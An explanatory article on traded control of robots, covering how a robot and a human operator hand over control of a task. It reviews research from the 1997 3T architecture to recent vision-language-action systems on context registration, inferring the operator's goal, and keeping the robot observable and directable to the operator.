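# Trading control between human and robot: how a robot takes over the work while the human can still watch and redirect it

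## What does it mean to trade control of a robot?

In traded control, a human and a robot take turns controlling the same machine, so only one of them chooses its movements at any moment. Aircraft autopilots are among the best-known examples. Traded control is also used in partly automated cars, space robotics and, more recently, robot arms that run on neural networks.

Suppose an operator wants to move a cup from a table to a shelf with a robot arm in another room. The operator watches the arm through a camera, steers it with a joystick until the gripper is a few centimetres from the cup, then lets go. The robot's software moves the gripper the rest of the way, grips the cup and begins to lift. The cup slips, so the operator grabs the joystick, brings the gripper back at a better angle and carries on by hand. Control has switched twice, first in a *robot takeover* and then in a *human takeover*.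 Because the robot had not asked for help, the human takeover was also an *override*. Engineers call an arrangement in which either side may start a switch *mixed initiative*. People divide work at this point in practice. *TEAR* (2026), a paper on passing control between a robot and a remote operator, cites research in which the person makes the coarse motion and the software does the fine manipulation.

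### The layers of control

Control of a robot covers several things, and one can be traded without the others. In *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (1997), Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues described the software they were using for robots at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The lowest level is the servos, the motor units that move the joints. Above them are *skills*, each of which brings about or maintains one state of the world, such as a firm grasp. A *sequencing* layer switches skills on and off in order and watches for events that show a step is finished or overdue. At the top, a *planning* layer turns a goal into a list of tasks. For example, if the goal is a cup on the shelf, the sequence is reach, grip, lift, carry and put down, and gripping is a skill.

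When the operator lets go, the robot takes over *lower-level control*, which is the moment-to-moment choice of movements, forces and grips used to carry out a task. Often it also decides the order of the steps. The human should keep control of the *goal*, the result the robot is working towards. For example, an operator who releases the joystick while moving a cup to a shelf still wants the cup on the shelf and has not agreed to any other result.

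Control can also be divided the other way, with the person handling the movements and the software handling the order of work. In a simulated space station that Kortenkamp and colleagues built, a person could carry out a grasp by hand while the sequencing layer kept choosing the steps and giving the person the next one.

Many current robots have no hand-written skills of this kind. They run a *policy*, a rule (usually a trained neural network) that turns what the robot senses into actions. *EDITH* (2026) gives a common formulation, $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, \ell_t)$. At each time step $t$, the policy takes an observation $o_t$, such as camera images and joint positions, and an instruction $\ell_t$ in words, and produces an action $a_t$. The robot acts, senses the result, and repeats. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a policy that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction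 into robot movements. Developers usually make one by taking a network that already handles pictures and text and training it further on robot data.

Some VLAs bring back the old layers. In the hierarchical designs that *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) surveys, a high-level policy first produces an intermediate output, such as a subtask in words ("grip the cup") or a path drawn on the image, and a low-level policy turns that into movements. A human can intervene in a VLA without this division by changing the instruction or the movements, but in a hierarchical one they can also change the subtask or path.

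### Four ways to move a cup

In *teleoperation*, a human directly controls the robot's movements from a distance. To move a cup with a robot arm, the operator steers the arm to the cup, closes the gripper, lifts, carries and lets go, and the arm does nothing by itself.

In *traded control*, the human and the robot take turns, as in the example, and only one of them has lower-level control at any time. In *shared control*, both contribute to the movements at the same time. The operator might push the joystick to the left while the software pulls the gripper towards the cup's handle, and the arm follows some mixture of the two.

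In *supervisory control*, the human sets tasks, watches and corrects, while the robot handles the movements. The operator might order "pick up the cup", then "put it on the shelf", and step in if something looks wrong. According to Fong, Thorpe and Baur in *Robot as Partner*, this differs from full autonomy mainly in who plans, since a supervisor breaks the problem into limited tasks, whereas an autonomous robot plans for itself from an abstract goal. They add that a supervisor may trade or share control along the way. The categories therefore overlap, and an operator who supervises for ten minutes and then takes the joystick has both supervised and traded control.

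Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, ran the same jobs under several of these arrangements. Thirteen people used a gamepad and a webcam picture to make a real robot arm stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. Each person tried each task three times with each method, and an attempt ended after 50 seconds or as soon as an object fell over. The robot's policy was a VLA named π0.5. At every step the arm executed the motion

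$$a = \alpha\, a_{\text{VLA}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{human}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the robot's share. Teleoperation keeps $\alpha$ at 0 and full autonomy keeps it at 1. In the method called takeover, $\alpha$ drops to 0 as soon as the person gives a command and returns to 1 when the person stops, which is traded control in its simplest form. In equal blending, $\alpha$ is 0.5 for as long as the person is giving commands, which is shared control. (The gripper followed separate rules.)

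| Real robot arm | VLA alone | Teleoperation | Takeover (traded) | Equal blending (shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Time per successful attempt | 44.8 s | 42.4 s | 37.8 s | 34.4 s |
| Time under human control | 0% | 100% | 44.3% | 45.4% |
| Workload reported by users (0–100) | – | 53.8 | 36.2 | 38.5 |

Takeover and blending both did much better than the human alone or the robot alone. The gap between them is less certain, because Zhou and colleagues compared each method only with teleoperation. The gap was wider in their simulated tasks, where takeover succeeded in 65.5% of attempts and blending in 44.0%, no better than teleoperation. One of those tasks required the person to push against the VLA for a long time, and with $\alpha$ at 0.5, equal and opposite commands add up to zero. Blending suits a robot that is doing roughly the right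 thing, but the human needs full control when the robot is heading for the wrong cup.

Other comparisons give neither form a general advantage. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), a user study of a remotely driven robot, found similar outcomes whether users pressed a button to take over or steered jointly with the software. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022), de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink disagreed for most of the article but settled on a compromise for cars, favoring traded control in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. They also noted that few experiments had compared the two directly.

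### A scale of five steps

Kortenkamp and colleagues arranged the forms of control on a scale and marked the software layer at which the human acts in each one.

| Step | Division of work | Layer at which the human acts |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The human controls every movement; the robot has no autonomy | Servos, bypassing the software layers |
| Guided | The human guides the robot throughout; the robot helps with, say, grasping or avoiding obstacles | Skills |
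| Traded | The robot does most tasks alone; the human takes complete control for a difficult subtask or to get the robot out of danger, then gives control back | Sequence and skills |
| Supervisory | The robot works almost alone; the human watches constantly and can stop or correct it | Sequence |
| Teaming | Human and robot each have full autonomy and communicate | Planning, by giving goals |

Guided control is a kind of shared control in the terms used above. Traded control is harder to classify, and Kortenkamp and colleagues called it "really a mixture of supervisory and guided control". The other four steps each keep the human at one layer. In traded control the human moves between layers, going down to the movements to bring the gripper to the cup, up to the sequence after letting go, and down again when the cup slips. Most of the difficulties of traded control arise during these moves.

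### How the words came apart

William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan introduced supervisory control, the oldest of the mixed forms, in 1967 for remote manipulation, when researchers were looking for ways to cope with delayed signals. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) later distinguished between sharing and trading control. Human and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade it when they work on the task at different times. Within about a decade, engineers were designing single machines for both. *Design and implementation of a robot control system* (Hayati and Venkataraman, 1989) reported early results from one at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, designed to take commands from a hand controller, an automatic planner or both combined.

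Later authors kept the terms "sharing" and "trading" but drew the line between them differently. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, counts three arrangements as sharing. In *extension*, one party adds to the other's power, as power steering does. In *relief*, the computer lightens the human's load. In *partitioning*, each party handles a complementary part of the job; in his example, the driver steers while the computer controls the speed. De Winter and colleagues would classify the speed control in that car as traded, because they judge each input separately. The classification depends on whether "the task" means driving or keeping a speed.

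*A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) gives the narrowest definition of shared control. Human and robot must act together in one continuous loop of sensing and acting, on a task that either could do alone under ideal conditions. This definition excludes warning systems. It also excludes traded control, because a human who hands over control leaves the loop and has to get back into it later.

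Everyday usage is looser. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists say "shared control" for any system in which the automation is imperfect and the human matters. Zhou and colleagues file their takeover method under "shared autonomy", although it switches control completely from one party to the other. Szakaly, Kim and Bejczy, also at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, used "traded" only for the robot's turn, when control is fully automatic. The scale in *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a paper on driving ground robots over rough terrain, runs from direct control through safeguarded and shared control to supervised autonomy, with no step for traded control. On a scale like that, a trade is a jump from one mode to another. The safest way to read this literature is to ignore the label and check whether the human and robot act at the same time or in turn.

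### Why anyone trades control

Human skill is scarce, and most of the work does not need it. Kortenkamp and colleagues were thinking of space operations, where an astronaut's time is expensive, and wanted to save that time for the difficult steps rather than the tedious and repetitive ones. Ordinary users also benefit from steering less. In the workload figures from Zhou and colleagues, they found steering all the time much more tiring than steering a little under half the time.

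Humans and robots also fail in different situations. Papanikolopoulos and Khosla (1992), in *Shared and Traded Telerobotic Visual Control*, had people and tracking software keep a robot-mounted camera on a target. The software did better than the people in some directions of motion, but when it lost the target, a human could compensate quickly. Current robot policies show the same pattern. In a simulated task used by Zhou and colleagues, π0.5 had to put a packet of cream cheese in a basket. It did well when the packet was near its usual place, but its success rate fell to 22.9% when the packet was 15 centimetres or more away. With an expert user's corrections blended in, the rate stayed at 94.4%.

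Distance is another reason to give a robot control over some of its movements. *Telerobotics*, by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, gives the delays for several space robots. ROTEX, a German arm that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993, had a round trip of six to seven seconds between command and response, too long to include force feedback in the control loop. For rovers on Mars the delay is several minutes, so operators define where a movement should end and the rover gets there using its own sensors. ROKVISS, a later German arm on the International Space Station, had a direct link with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, which let operators on the ground feel the forces on the arm. With a six-second delay, an operator who saw a cup slipping from the gripper would respond after it had fallen, so the robot has to sense the slip and tighten its grip itself.

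Trading can also free the human to attend to something else, but according to Abbink and colleagues, only if the system recognises every situation that needs a human and announces it early enough for the human to get back into the task.

Some users prefer to work without the robot's help. Zhou and colleagues also worked with a man with quadriplegia who had long experience of controlling robots. On the real arm, he finished tasks 15.5% faster with the mixed methods than with teleoperation, and succeeded equally often. He still ranked teleoperation first and reported a lower workload with it. The researchers suspect that his unusual expertise explains this, and one user is too few to generalize from, but other studies of assistive robots have also found people who would rather keep control than perform better.

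### What stops when the robot takes over

A joystick lets the operator command the arm and stay informed about what it is doing. Niemeyer and colleagues explain that a force-feedback handle measures the hand's motion and also pushes back with forces from the remote arm, so the operator can feel the gripper touch the table. Even with a plain joystick, the operator knows where the gripper is going because they are steering it. The operator never has to state a goal, because it is implicit in the steering, and can change it by steering in a different direction.

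When a robot takes over from a human operator, the operator can no longer easily tell what it is aiming for or redirect it. Suppose the robot is reaching for one of two cups. The camera still shows where the gripper is, but the operator can only guess which cup the robot is heading for. If the operator now prefers the other cup, the only way to redirect the robot with the joystick is to seize control, which ends the robot's turn. This is the central problem of traded control. According to Abbink and colleagues, a robot that receives control must take over both the movements and the communication through which the human monitors its performance and influences its goals.

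That communication has to run both ways. Kortenkamp and colleagues wanted the machine to make its status, goals, beliefs and intentions available to the human, which later writers call *observability*. The human in turn should be able to change the robot's goals and constraints, or correct its picture of the situation, without taking over the movements (*directability*). The human can do some of this in words, which VLAs accept as input. But *EDITH* points out that language captures only the part of a person's intent that the person puts into words. The instruction "Put the cup on the shelf" doesn't mention the vase next to it, which a person using a joystick would have steered around.

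Shared control avoids some of the problem because the human and robot communicate continuously. If both push on the same handle, each can sense what the other is trying to do. Abbink and colleagues favour shared control largely for that reason, but they concede that solid evidence for its advantage over traded control is lacking because researchers, themselves included, have mostly compared it with manual control.

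*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that an emergency button or takeover interface gives little protection if the operator lacks information, training, physical access or time. It also calls for every transfer of control to be explicit, with a record of whether the recipient took over, because otherwise each side may expect the other to act. For example, a cup could fall while the operator waits for the robot to tighten its grip and the robot waits for a command.

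The robot also loses information. While the operator was steering, the cup moved, other things on the table may have moved, and some steps of the task may already be complete. The software has to update its record to reflect these changes, which is called *context registration*, before it can safely start moving the robot.

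## What must the robot find out before it takes over from a human?

A robot that takes over partway through a task needs to know the current state of the world, the steps already done and the operator's goal. The goal matters because if the operator lets go of the joystick while the robot is holding a cup in mid-air, the cup could have been on its way to the shelf, the sink or a person's hand.

Context registration, as Kortenkamp and colleagues describe it, covers the state of the world, the progress of the task, and how the human sees the world. The robot's record can be wrong in two ways. The human may forget a step that the robot expects to be finished, such as securing a fastener. They thought that more often the human finishes the step but leaves a side effect, such as a tool lying at a slightly different angle. A robot that reaches for the tool at its old angle could miss it or knock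 it away.

### Keeping watch while the human works

The 3T software, named for its three tiers, keeps the robot's monitoring running while the human has the controls, so that the robot is "watching and thinking, but not doing". This depends on how 3T divides the work between planning, sequencing and skills.

Each task on the planner's list corresponds to one or more routines in the sequencing layer, called reactive action packages (RAPs). The sequencer breaks a RAP into smaller ones until it reaches a primitive action, such as closing a gripper. It then switches on the skills that perform the action and the monitors that signal when the expected change has happened in the world.

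Skills in 3T are either *blocks*, which act on the world, or *events*, which monitor it through the sensors. Because the two are separate, a human can close the gripper in place of the block while the event still checks for a firm grasp. The sequencer can then mark the step complete, just as it would if the robot had closed the gripper itself. If the check were part of the code that closes the gripper, it would not run when a human did the closing.

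Sometimes the robot can't use its usual sensor. For example, if a device's electrical control is disabled and a person has to throw a manual switch, the robot can't rely on the electrical signal, so it may watch the switch through a camera.

When the robot resumes, it updates its memory before it acts. Checking everything would take too long, so it checks only the states that the human's actions probably affected. After a grasp, for example, it checks all of its arms.

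### The wrong arm

In an example from Kortenkamp and colleagues' simulated space station, StationWorld, a robot with several arms has to pick up a light and put it in a pouch. The user chooses a semi-autonomous mode, in which the software prompts the user before each primitive action to choose whether the human or the robot should perform it.

The left arm is already at the light, and the user decides to do the grasp by hand. The software tells the user what to do and starts watching for a grasp by the left arm. The user commands the right arm by mistake, and it grasps a nearby fire extinguisher. The software keeps waiting because the left arm hasn't grasped anything. The user notices the mistake and commands the left arm to grasp the light. The monitor then reports the expected event, and the sequencer moves on to the next step. The user selects "robot takes over", and the robot puts the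 light in the pouch.

The right arm is still holding a fire extinguisher that is not in the plan. The robot's memory includes the extinguisher anyway, because the programmers had given the grasping RAP a special method for use with a human. After the human's grasp, this method checks every other arm that could have picked something up. The user can therefore tell the robot to empty its right arm, and the robot puts the extinguisher in the pouch too, where it puts anything that is not a tool.

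The recovery worked because someone had foreseen this kind of mistake. If a user had knocked something loose with the arm's elbow, checking the grippers would not have revealed it. Kortenkamp and colleagues acknowledged the burden on designers, who had to work out for each RAP which human actions might leave the robot's memory wrong. They hoped that a planner able to devise its own recovery steps would reduce this work. The software also waited without warning the user about the wrong arm, so an inattentive user might have kept waiting too.

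### What the prototype still lacked

From these first trials the researchers drew up requirements for the sequencing layer:

- The user and the planner can both change the robot's level of autonomy, including in the middle of a sequence.
- Extra checks look for changes that the human made by accident while steering.
- The software recognises when a sequence has failed and asks the human to step in.
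- Periodic monitors catch changes that the current task gave no reason to expect.
- When the level of autonomy changes, the human can correct the robot's beliefs, because sensors can't detect everything.
- The user can hand over a group of steps at once, without a question before each one, and can set points where the software stops to ask again.

Relying on the human to report changes is hard because people don't know what the robot has missed. An operator who has loosened a screw may not think to mention it. Kortenkamp and colleagues therefore wanted the interface to show what the robot had in memory and what it still needed to find out. The software could check the conditions that each manual step should have produced and ask the human about any it could not confirm. A log of what the robot had observed during the human's turn would help both of them find errors and gaps.

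Much of this was still a plan in 1997. The team had not yet applied the planning layer to traded control, and the human started every change in the level of autonomy. They ran their trials in simulation, and work on the Space Shuttle's arm was still to come.

Two years later, the system included the planner and a real arm. In *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues described a robot that maintained a mock experiment bay. Only a human could remove the bay's protective blanket. The robot then had to take off a cover, change a battery, tighten two bolts and hold up crystals for a human expert to judge. The planner assigned the steps to the human or the robot, and the user could change the assignments and ask for a new plan. While the human removed the blanket, the software used a colour camera to detect when it was off.

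The team had first tried scanning the work area with the cameras at regular intervals, which was slow and used a lot of resources. The new system looked for an object only when an operation needed it, and only if its last known position was old or an operation had just failed. If someone moved the battery while steering the arm, the robot could find it again before gripping it. This avoids many scans, but the robot could miss a displaced object in the arm's path if no step needs that object.

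The user could take control at any point, nudge the arm into place and give control back. Before resuming, the software checked that nothing significant had changed. A checklist on the screen showed each step with its status, who was responsible for it, and the predicted and actual values of the states it affected. A mismatch between those values suggests that the record is wrong. The article describes how the system worked in this one scenario but doesn't measure how often the checks caught a change.

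### Telling the robot what happened

Language models have made it much easier for a human to report changes. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), a language model planned for two robots that collected rubbish in a mock home. When an action failed, the model could request help and suspend its planning. An operator wearing a headset then steered the robot arm to solve the problem and reported in ordinary words what had been done, for example that the arm had picked up a towel and placed it on the other robot. The model then updated its account of the situation and planned the next steps.

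Twelve people tried to collect six pieces of rubbish within 25 minutes. They collected an average of 1.6 pieces with this system, 2.7 when they steered throughout, and none when the robots worked alone. When working alone, the robots sometimes dropped an object without detecting it and went on searching for the object. The comparison doesn't show how much the reports helped, because every participant who used them also steered the arm. Testing a version in which the operator fixed the problem but sent no report would have separated the two effects. All participants also tried the three methods in the same order.

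Many learned policies keep no list of steps for a person to correct, so they have to estimate progress from camera images. *PRTS* (2026) tests this ability. In one trial, a person moved one of three gears back to where it started after the robot had assembled them. The policy detected that the instruction was no longer fulfilled and put the gear back in the assembly, whereas a policy that had learned only the order of the movements might have stopped. It recovered consistently in about five such trials per task. The people in these trials disturbed the objects without steering the robot, but a policy that takes over after teleoperation must also work out what remains to be done. In *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026), the software compares the scene with every phase of the task after a human has steered, since the human may have completed part of it.

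Policies also lose track of where they are in a task when no human is involved. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, examined 193 failed attempts at simulated kitchen tasks by the VLA Xiaomi-Robotics-1. They estimated that it had lost track of the task's order or progress in 19% of the failures. For example, when told to put two pieces of broccoli in a pot and stir, it added one and started stirring. In another 24% of failures, it went for the wrong object, although it had the instruction in words.

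### One action, several missions

In all of these systems, the robot had its goal before the human touched the controls. The user of the 1999 system selected tasks from a menu, and Hasegawa and colleagues gave their planner a written instruction to collect all the rubbish. An operator who starts steering with a joystick may have given no instruction, in which case the robot has to work out the goal from the steering before it can finish the job.

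A robot often can't infer the operator's goal from movements alone. *I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator who makes a robot grasp an apple. The grasp can look the same whether the apple is going onto a plate, into a basket or to a person. The paper therefore distinguishes the *ongoing action*, such as "pick up the apple", from the *ongoing mission*, the immediate goal that the action serves, such as "put the apple on the plate". A robot that recognises only the action can complete the grasp but doesn't know where to go next.

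Their Vision-Intention Model, or VIM, infers both. It is a vision-language model, a network that takes in pictures and text and produces text. At time $t$ it computes

$$(\widehat{OA}_t, \widehat{OM}_t) = f(H_t, C_t)$$

where $\widehat{OA}_t$ and $\widehat{OM}_t$ are its predictions of the action and the mission. $H_t$ is a short visual history, four frames from each available camera, and $C_t$ is a written list of the actions already completed in the current mission. The goal inference therefore depends on the record of progress. Without the list, the model did worse at predicting both the action and the mission.

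To train VIM, the researchers assembled 6,600 recordings of robot tasks from eleven sources. Each came with an instruction for the whole task, which a large language model split into actions. The model also grouped consecutive actions into missions where they clearly served one goal. A second model found the start and end of each action in the video, and people then checked and corrected about half of the recordings. This produced 13,653 action labels paired with 9,702 mission labels. VIM learned to produce these pairs from the pictures and the list of completed actions, without seeing the instruction.

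The researchers compared VIM's wording with the correct label on 550 recordings kept out of training. They used another network to turn each sentence into a vector and took the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They also checked how often the correct mission was among the ten labels, out of 539, closest to the prediction.

| Model | Similarity, action | Similarity, mission | Correct mission in top ten |
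|---|---|---|---|
| VIM | 0.825 | 0.821 | 78.8% |
| Same network before training on these labels | 0.581 | 0.564 | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.581 | 0.554 | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.563 | 0.470 | 29.9% |

VIM's scores fell to 0.726 and 0.717 when neither the action label nor the mission label had appeared in training, but they were still well above the others. These scores don't measure how often the robot would have done the right thing. "Put the apple on the plate" and "put the apple in the basket" share most of their words and could score as quite similar, but a robot that confused them would put the apple in the wrong place.

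VIM's mission score also rose surprisingly little as it saw more of the operator's movements. It was 0.776 at the start of an action, when VIM had only one moment's pictures and the list of completed steps, and 0.849 when the action was 95% complete. Much of the prediction therefore seems to come from what people usually do in such a scene. This works well for an egg next to an egg tray. It would probably work less well for an operator who wants the egg somewhere unusual, and that operator most needs a robot that responds to the steering.

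### Checking the guess with the operator

A wrong guess does less harm if the human sees it before the robot acts on it. In the real-world trials by Jia and colleagues, the operator steered a robot arm with a sensor glove while VIM predicted the mission in a sentence. If the prediction was right, the operator confirmed it, and π0.5 continued the task with that sentence as its instruction. The operator could later take back control of the arm, and the software then re-anchored the glove to it.

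The arm had five tasks: placing an apple, placing a banana, putting an egg in a tray, sweeping up rubbish with a tool, and putting several fruits on a plate one after another. The apple and banana were in the same scene, so the model had to identify which one the operator was approaching. In the sweeping task, it had to infer the goal from the tool. The researchers trained π0.5 on at least 100 demonstrations of each task, then ran each task five times with each prediction model.

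Operators spent 34.6% less time steering with VIM than with GPT-4o in its place, and 39.8% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. Both percentages compare VIM with another model, not with steering the whole task by hand. VIM reduced steering time on every task. The difference was clearest on the sweeping task, where neither GPT model produced a usable prediction and the operator had to do everything. Less steering did not always make the job faster, because π0.5 moved more slowly than a skilled operator.

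Speed matters for the prediction as well, because many of these actions last only a few seconds. A model that takes three seconds might propose picking up an apple that the operator is already putting down. VIM took 0.70 to 0.81 seconds on average, depending on the task, compared with about two seconds for Luna and more than three for GPT-4o.

VIM lacks a reliable measure of its own confidence. If it were calibrated, predictions given 80% confidence would be right about 80% of the time, and the software could withhold proposals below some confidence level. Without such a measure, the operator has to judge every proposal unaided. Confirming proposals also takes attention, and a person who has approved ten correct missions in a row may read the eleventh less carefully.

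### Choosing from a list of skills

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) allows a narrower range of goals and is more cautious about when the robot takes over. The robot has a fixed library of skills, such as picking up, pouring, pushing a door and driving to a landmark. An intent is a pair $z = (l, o)$ of a skill $l$ and an object $o$, for example "pour" and "the pot". A vision-language model lists the pairs that make sense in the scene, leaving out "place", for instance, when the gripper is empty. A second model call chooses among them based on how the human has recently steered the robot.

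This happens in the background while the user steers. To estimate its confidence, the system asks the model for a choice $K$ times in parallel and speaks up only if enough of the answers agree:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(\hat{z}^k = \hat{z}^{\text{mode}}) \ge \eta$$

$\hat{z}^{\text{mode}}$ is the most common answer and $\eta$ is the number of matching answers required. Requiring this agreement reduced the share of wrong predictions in offline tests. For example, when the gripper was still between a basket and a bag, the system waited until the movement made the choice clearer. Matching answers can still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake several times.

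Once the answers agree, the robot says its guess aloud, and the user presses one key to accept it or another to refuse it. If the user refuses, they keep steering until the next attempt. If they accept, the robot performs the skill and then invites them to take over again.

Thirteen people used CASPER to control a mobile robot with an arm in three multi-step tasks. They succeeded in 88.9% of attempts and took 218.5 seconds on average, compared with 76.4% and 256.0 seconds when they steered everything themselves. But a robot that takes over with the wrong goal can leave the human worse off than one that never takes over. With two older methods of inferring the target, people succeeded in only 40.3% and 45.0% of attempts, although the methods used the same skills and CASPER supplied the skill the user wanted. These methods relied heavily on which object the gripper was approaching. In one offline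 case, such a method inferred that the user wanted to pour pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had come closer to the box than to the pan.

Jia and colleagues object that CASPER infers only the current step, so it can't tell what should follow a grasp. CASPER's user has to steer again to show each new intent, whereas a VIM mission can cover several actions. However, every option on CASPER's list matches a skill the robot has, while VIM's free wording can describe a mission that the policy has never learned. Jia and colleagues did not include CASPER in their tests, so their results don't show which method would save an operator more work. Neither method can express everything a person might want. Liu and colleagues note that a skill and an object can't capture a particular path or style of movement, and a sentence such as "put the apple on the plate" leaves those out as well.

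### When a model has been steering

The same difficulties arise when the previous controller was other software. In Shen and colleagues' RoboHarness-Zero, a VLA controls a simulated kitchen robot while a vision-language model supervises it. Both have the written instruction, so the supervisor doesn't have to infer the goal. It makes its own plan and periodically checks the camera images for progress on the current step. If the robot stalls or moves toward the wrong object, the supervisor first rewords the instruction. It can take over the arm after two confirmed physical failures on the same step, or earlier if the robot drops something, moves unsafely or grasps the wrong object.

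When told to put a cucumber-peeling tool on a chopping board, the policy brought a knife, even after the model had specified the green-handled peeler. The model then moved the gripper to the peeler and returned control to the policy, which finished the task.

Before a hand-back, the model moves the robot's base and hand so that the target is visible and within reach, without releasing anything the robot is holding. The model then reissues the instruction for the current step, which indicates the policy's place in the task, and checks for progress after a short run of new actions. *Reasoning on Call* (2026) describes a stricter sequence for a similar system, in which the supervising agent keeps control until it has verified the result of the whole subtask, and records the result in memory. The agent also discards any actions the policy had prepared earlier, because many policies predict movements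 in batches, and a batch computed before the takeover would no longer fit the scene.

Supervision helped overall. On 200 simulated scenes, the success rate of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 rose from 57.5% to 70.5% with GPT-6 Astra as the supervising model. It gained 37 scenes that the policy had failed alone and lost 11 that it had solved. Repeating the original instruction every eight seconds without any supervising model gave 56.5%. The benefit of the takeovers is much less clear:

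| Strongest action by the supervising model | Scenes | Successes | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched only | 104 | 102 | 10 | 0 |
| Reworded the instruction | 31 | 19 | 12 | 2 |
| Took over the arm | 65 | 20 | 15 | 9 |

The success rate after a takeover is low partly because the model usually took over only after other things had failed. Some of the 15 gains look real, since repeating the instruction reproduced only three of them. The losses are harder to interpret because all 11 scenes lost under supervision also failed when the software just repeated the instruction, so some might have failed on a second attempt anyway. In three of those scenes, a corrective grasp missed and a flaw in the takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, so the robot couldn't try again.

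A stronger policy has more to lose from such interruptions. If it succeeds alone in a share $b$ of scenes, and supervision preserves a share $r$ of those successes and rescues a share $s$ of the failures, the new success rate is

$$br + (1-b)s$$

For Xiaomi-Robotics-1, $b$ was 0.575, $r$ was 0.904 and $s$ was 0.435. Shen and colleagues calculate that with the same rescue rate ($s$), a policy that already succeeded 95% of the time ($b$) would need to keep about 98% of its successes ($r$) to break even.

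The researchers did not test the system without its hand-back checks, so it is unknown how much the checks contributed. The checks did not solve every problem. The researchers looked at 35 cases in which the model's first intervention directly followed a recorded error. The robot later completed the affected step in 20 cases and failed in 13, and the outcome was unclear in two. In five of the 13 failures, the model had returned control, but the policy could not find or select its target from where the model had left the robot.

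## What must the robot show the human while it is in control?

Once the robot has a goal and an up-to-date record of the scene, it can start moving. The operator then needs something to replace the information they used to get from steering.

| What the operator needs to know | How the operator knew it while steering | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Camera picture and the feel of the handle | Positions, forces and the robot's own map of the scene |
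| Current goal | The operator chose it | The goal in words, or a mark on the target |
| Next step | The operator was about to do it | A path drawn ahead of the robot, or a preview of the arm's next position |
| Confidence | The operator's own doubts | A warning that names what is in doubt |
| Reason for a change of plan | The operator made the change | A short explanation |
| Who is in control | The operator's hand was on the joystick | A permanent indicator and a signal at each switch |

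A screen that showed all of this at once could make the robot as hard to follow as one that showed none of it, so designers need a way to decide what to show.

### Automation as a team member

When a person and an automated system fail together, the person has traditionally taken the blame. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that many such systems work only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate badly. They wanted designers to build in observability and directability from the start.

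In 2004, Klein, Woods and colleagues extended this into ten challenges for making automation a "team player". A machine should show its status and intentions, interpret its partners' signals, behave predictably, accept direction and negotiate over goals. It should also help manage everyone's attention and limit the effort of coordinating.

Lists like this give an engineer little idea of what to build. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, tried to close that gap with a design method based on three properties:

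- *Observability* means making the relevant parts of one's status visible to others, along with what one knows about the team, the task and the surroundings.
- *Predictability* means acting in a way that others can rely on when they plan their own actions.
- *Directability* means being able to direct the behaviour of others and to take direction from them. It covers orders, but also suggestions and warnings.

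A robot can have one of these properties without the others. If the screen shows exactly where the gripper is but not where it will go next, the gripper is observable but not predictable. Johnson and colleagues also count a movement as predictable if it lets an onlooker infer its purpose. But an arm that takes the expected straight path towards two cups standing close together may not reveal which cup it will grip.

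All three properties apply to the human as well as the robot. They are needed because of what Johnson and colleagues call *interdependence*, the relationships through which partners manage what they need from each other. A need is "hard" if one partner can't do the job alone, and "soft" if help would only make the job quicker or more reliable. Even a robot that can put the cup on the shelf unaided has reason to report its progress, since the operator might notice a problem that its sensors miss. But Johnson and colleagues warn against maximizing any of the three properties, and want only enough of each to support the relationships that the designer has chosen.

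### From a hose to an interface

The team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition tried the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve.

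For the pick-up, the designers split the job into steps and listed the knowledge, skills and abilities that each step required. They then rated the robot and the operator on each step as able to do it (green), not fully reliable (yellow), lacking some of the capacity (orange) or lacking all of it (red). A second rating showed whether the other partner's help would add efficiency (green), reliability (yellow), a missing capacity (orange) or nothing (red).

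The ratings indicate what the interface needs. The robot could not verify its own grasp, so the operator had to do it. To judge the grasp, the operator must see the hand and the hose together (observability). The operator must then be able to change what the robot does next based on that judgment (directability). The robot must also stop for the judgment at a point where the operator expects it (predictability).

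| Step | Robot | Operator | The interface must show | The interface must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize the hose | Can't | Can easily | Live video | The hose's position and orientation |
| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Which positions the arm can reach, and where the hand can grip | A new hand position, or commands to single joints |
| Check the grasp | Can't | Can, with a good view | Hand and hose from a useful angle | A correction, a repeat or a skipped step |

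The designers had to leave other steps, such as walking, to the robot. With a half-second delay, an operator can't help a walking robot keep its balance, so the team concentrated on making the walking reliable.

The operator could not check the grasp on video because the robot's hand covered the hose. The team therefore added a three-dimensional model of the scene, built from the robot's own estimates, which the operator could view from any angle. Over five runs of the hose task, the operator changed the angle an average of 34 times per run. Of the commands the operator gave through either the video or the model, 87% went through the model.

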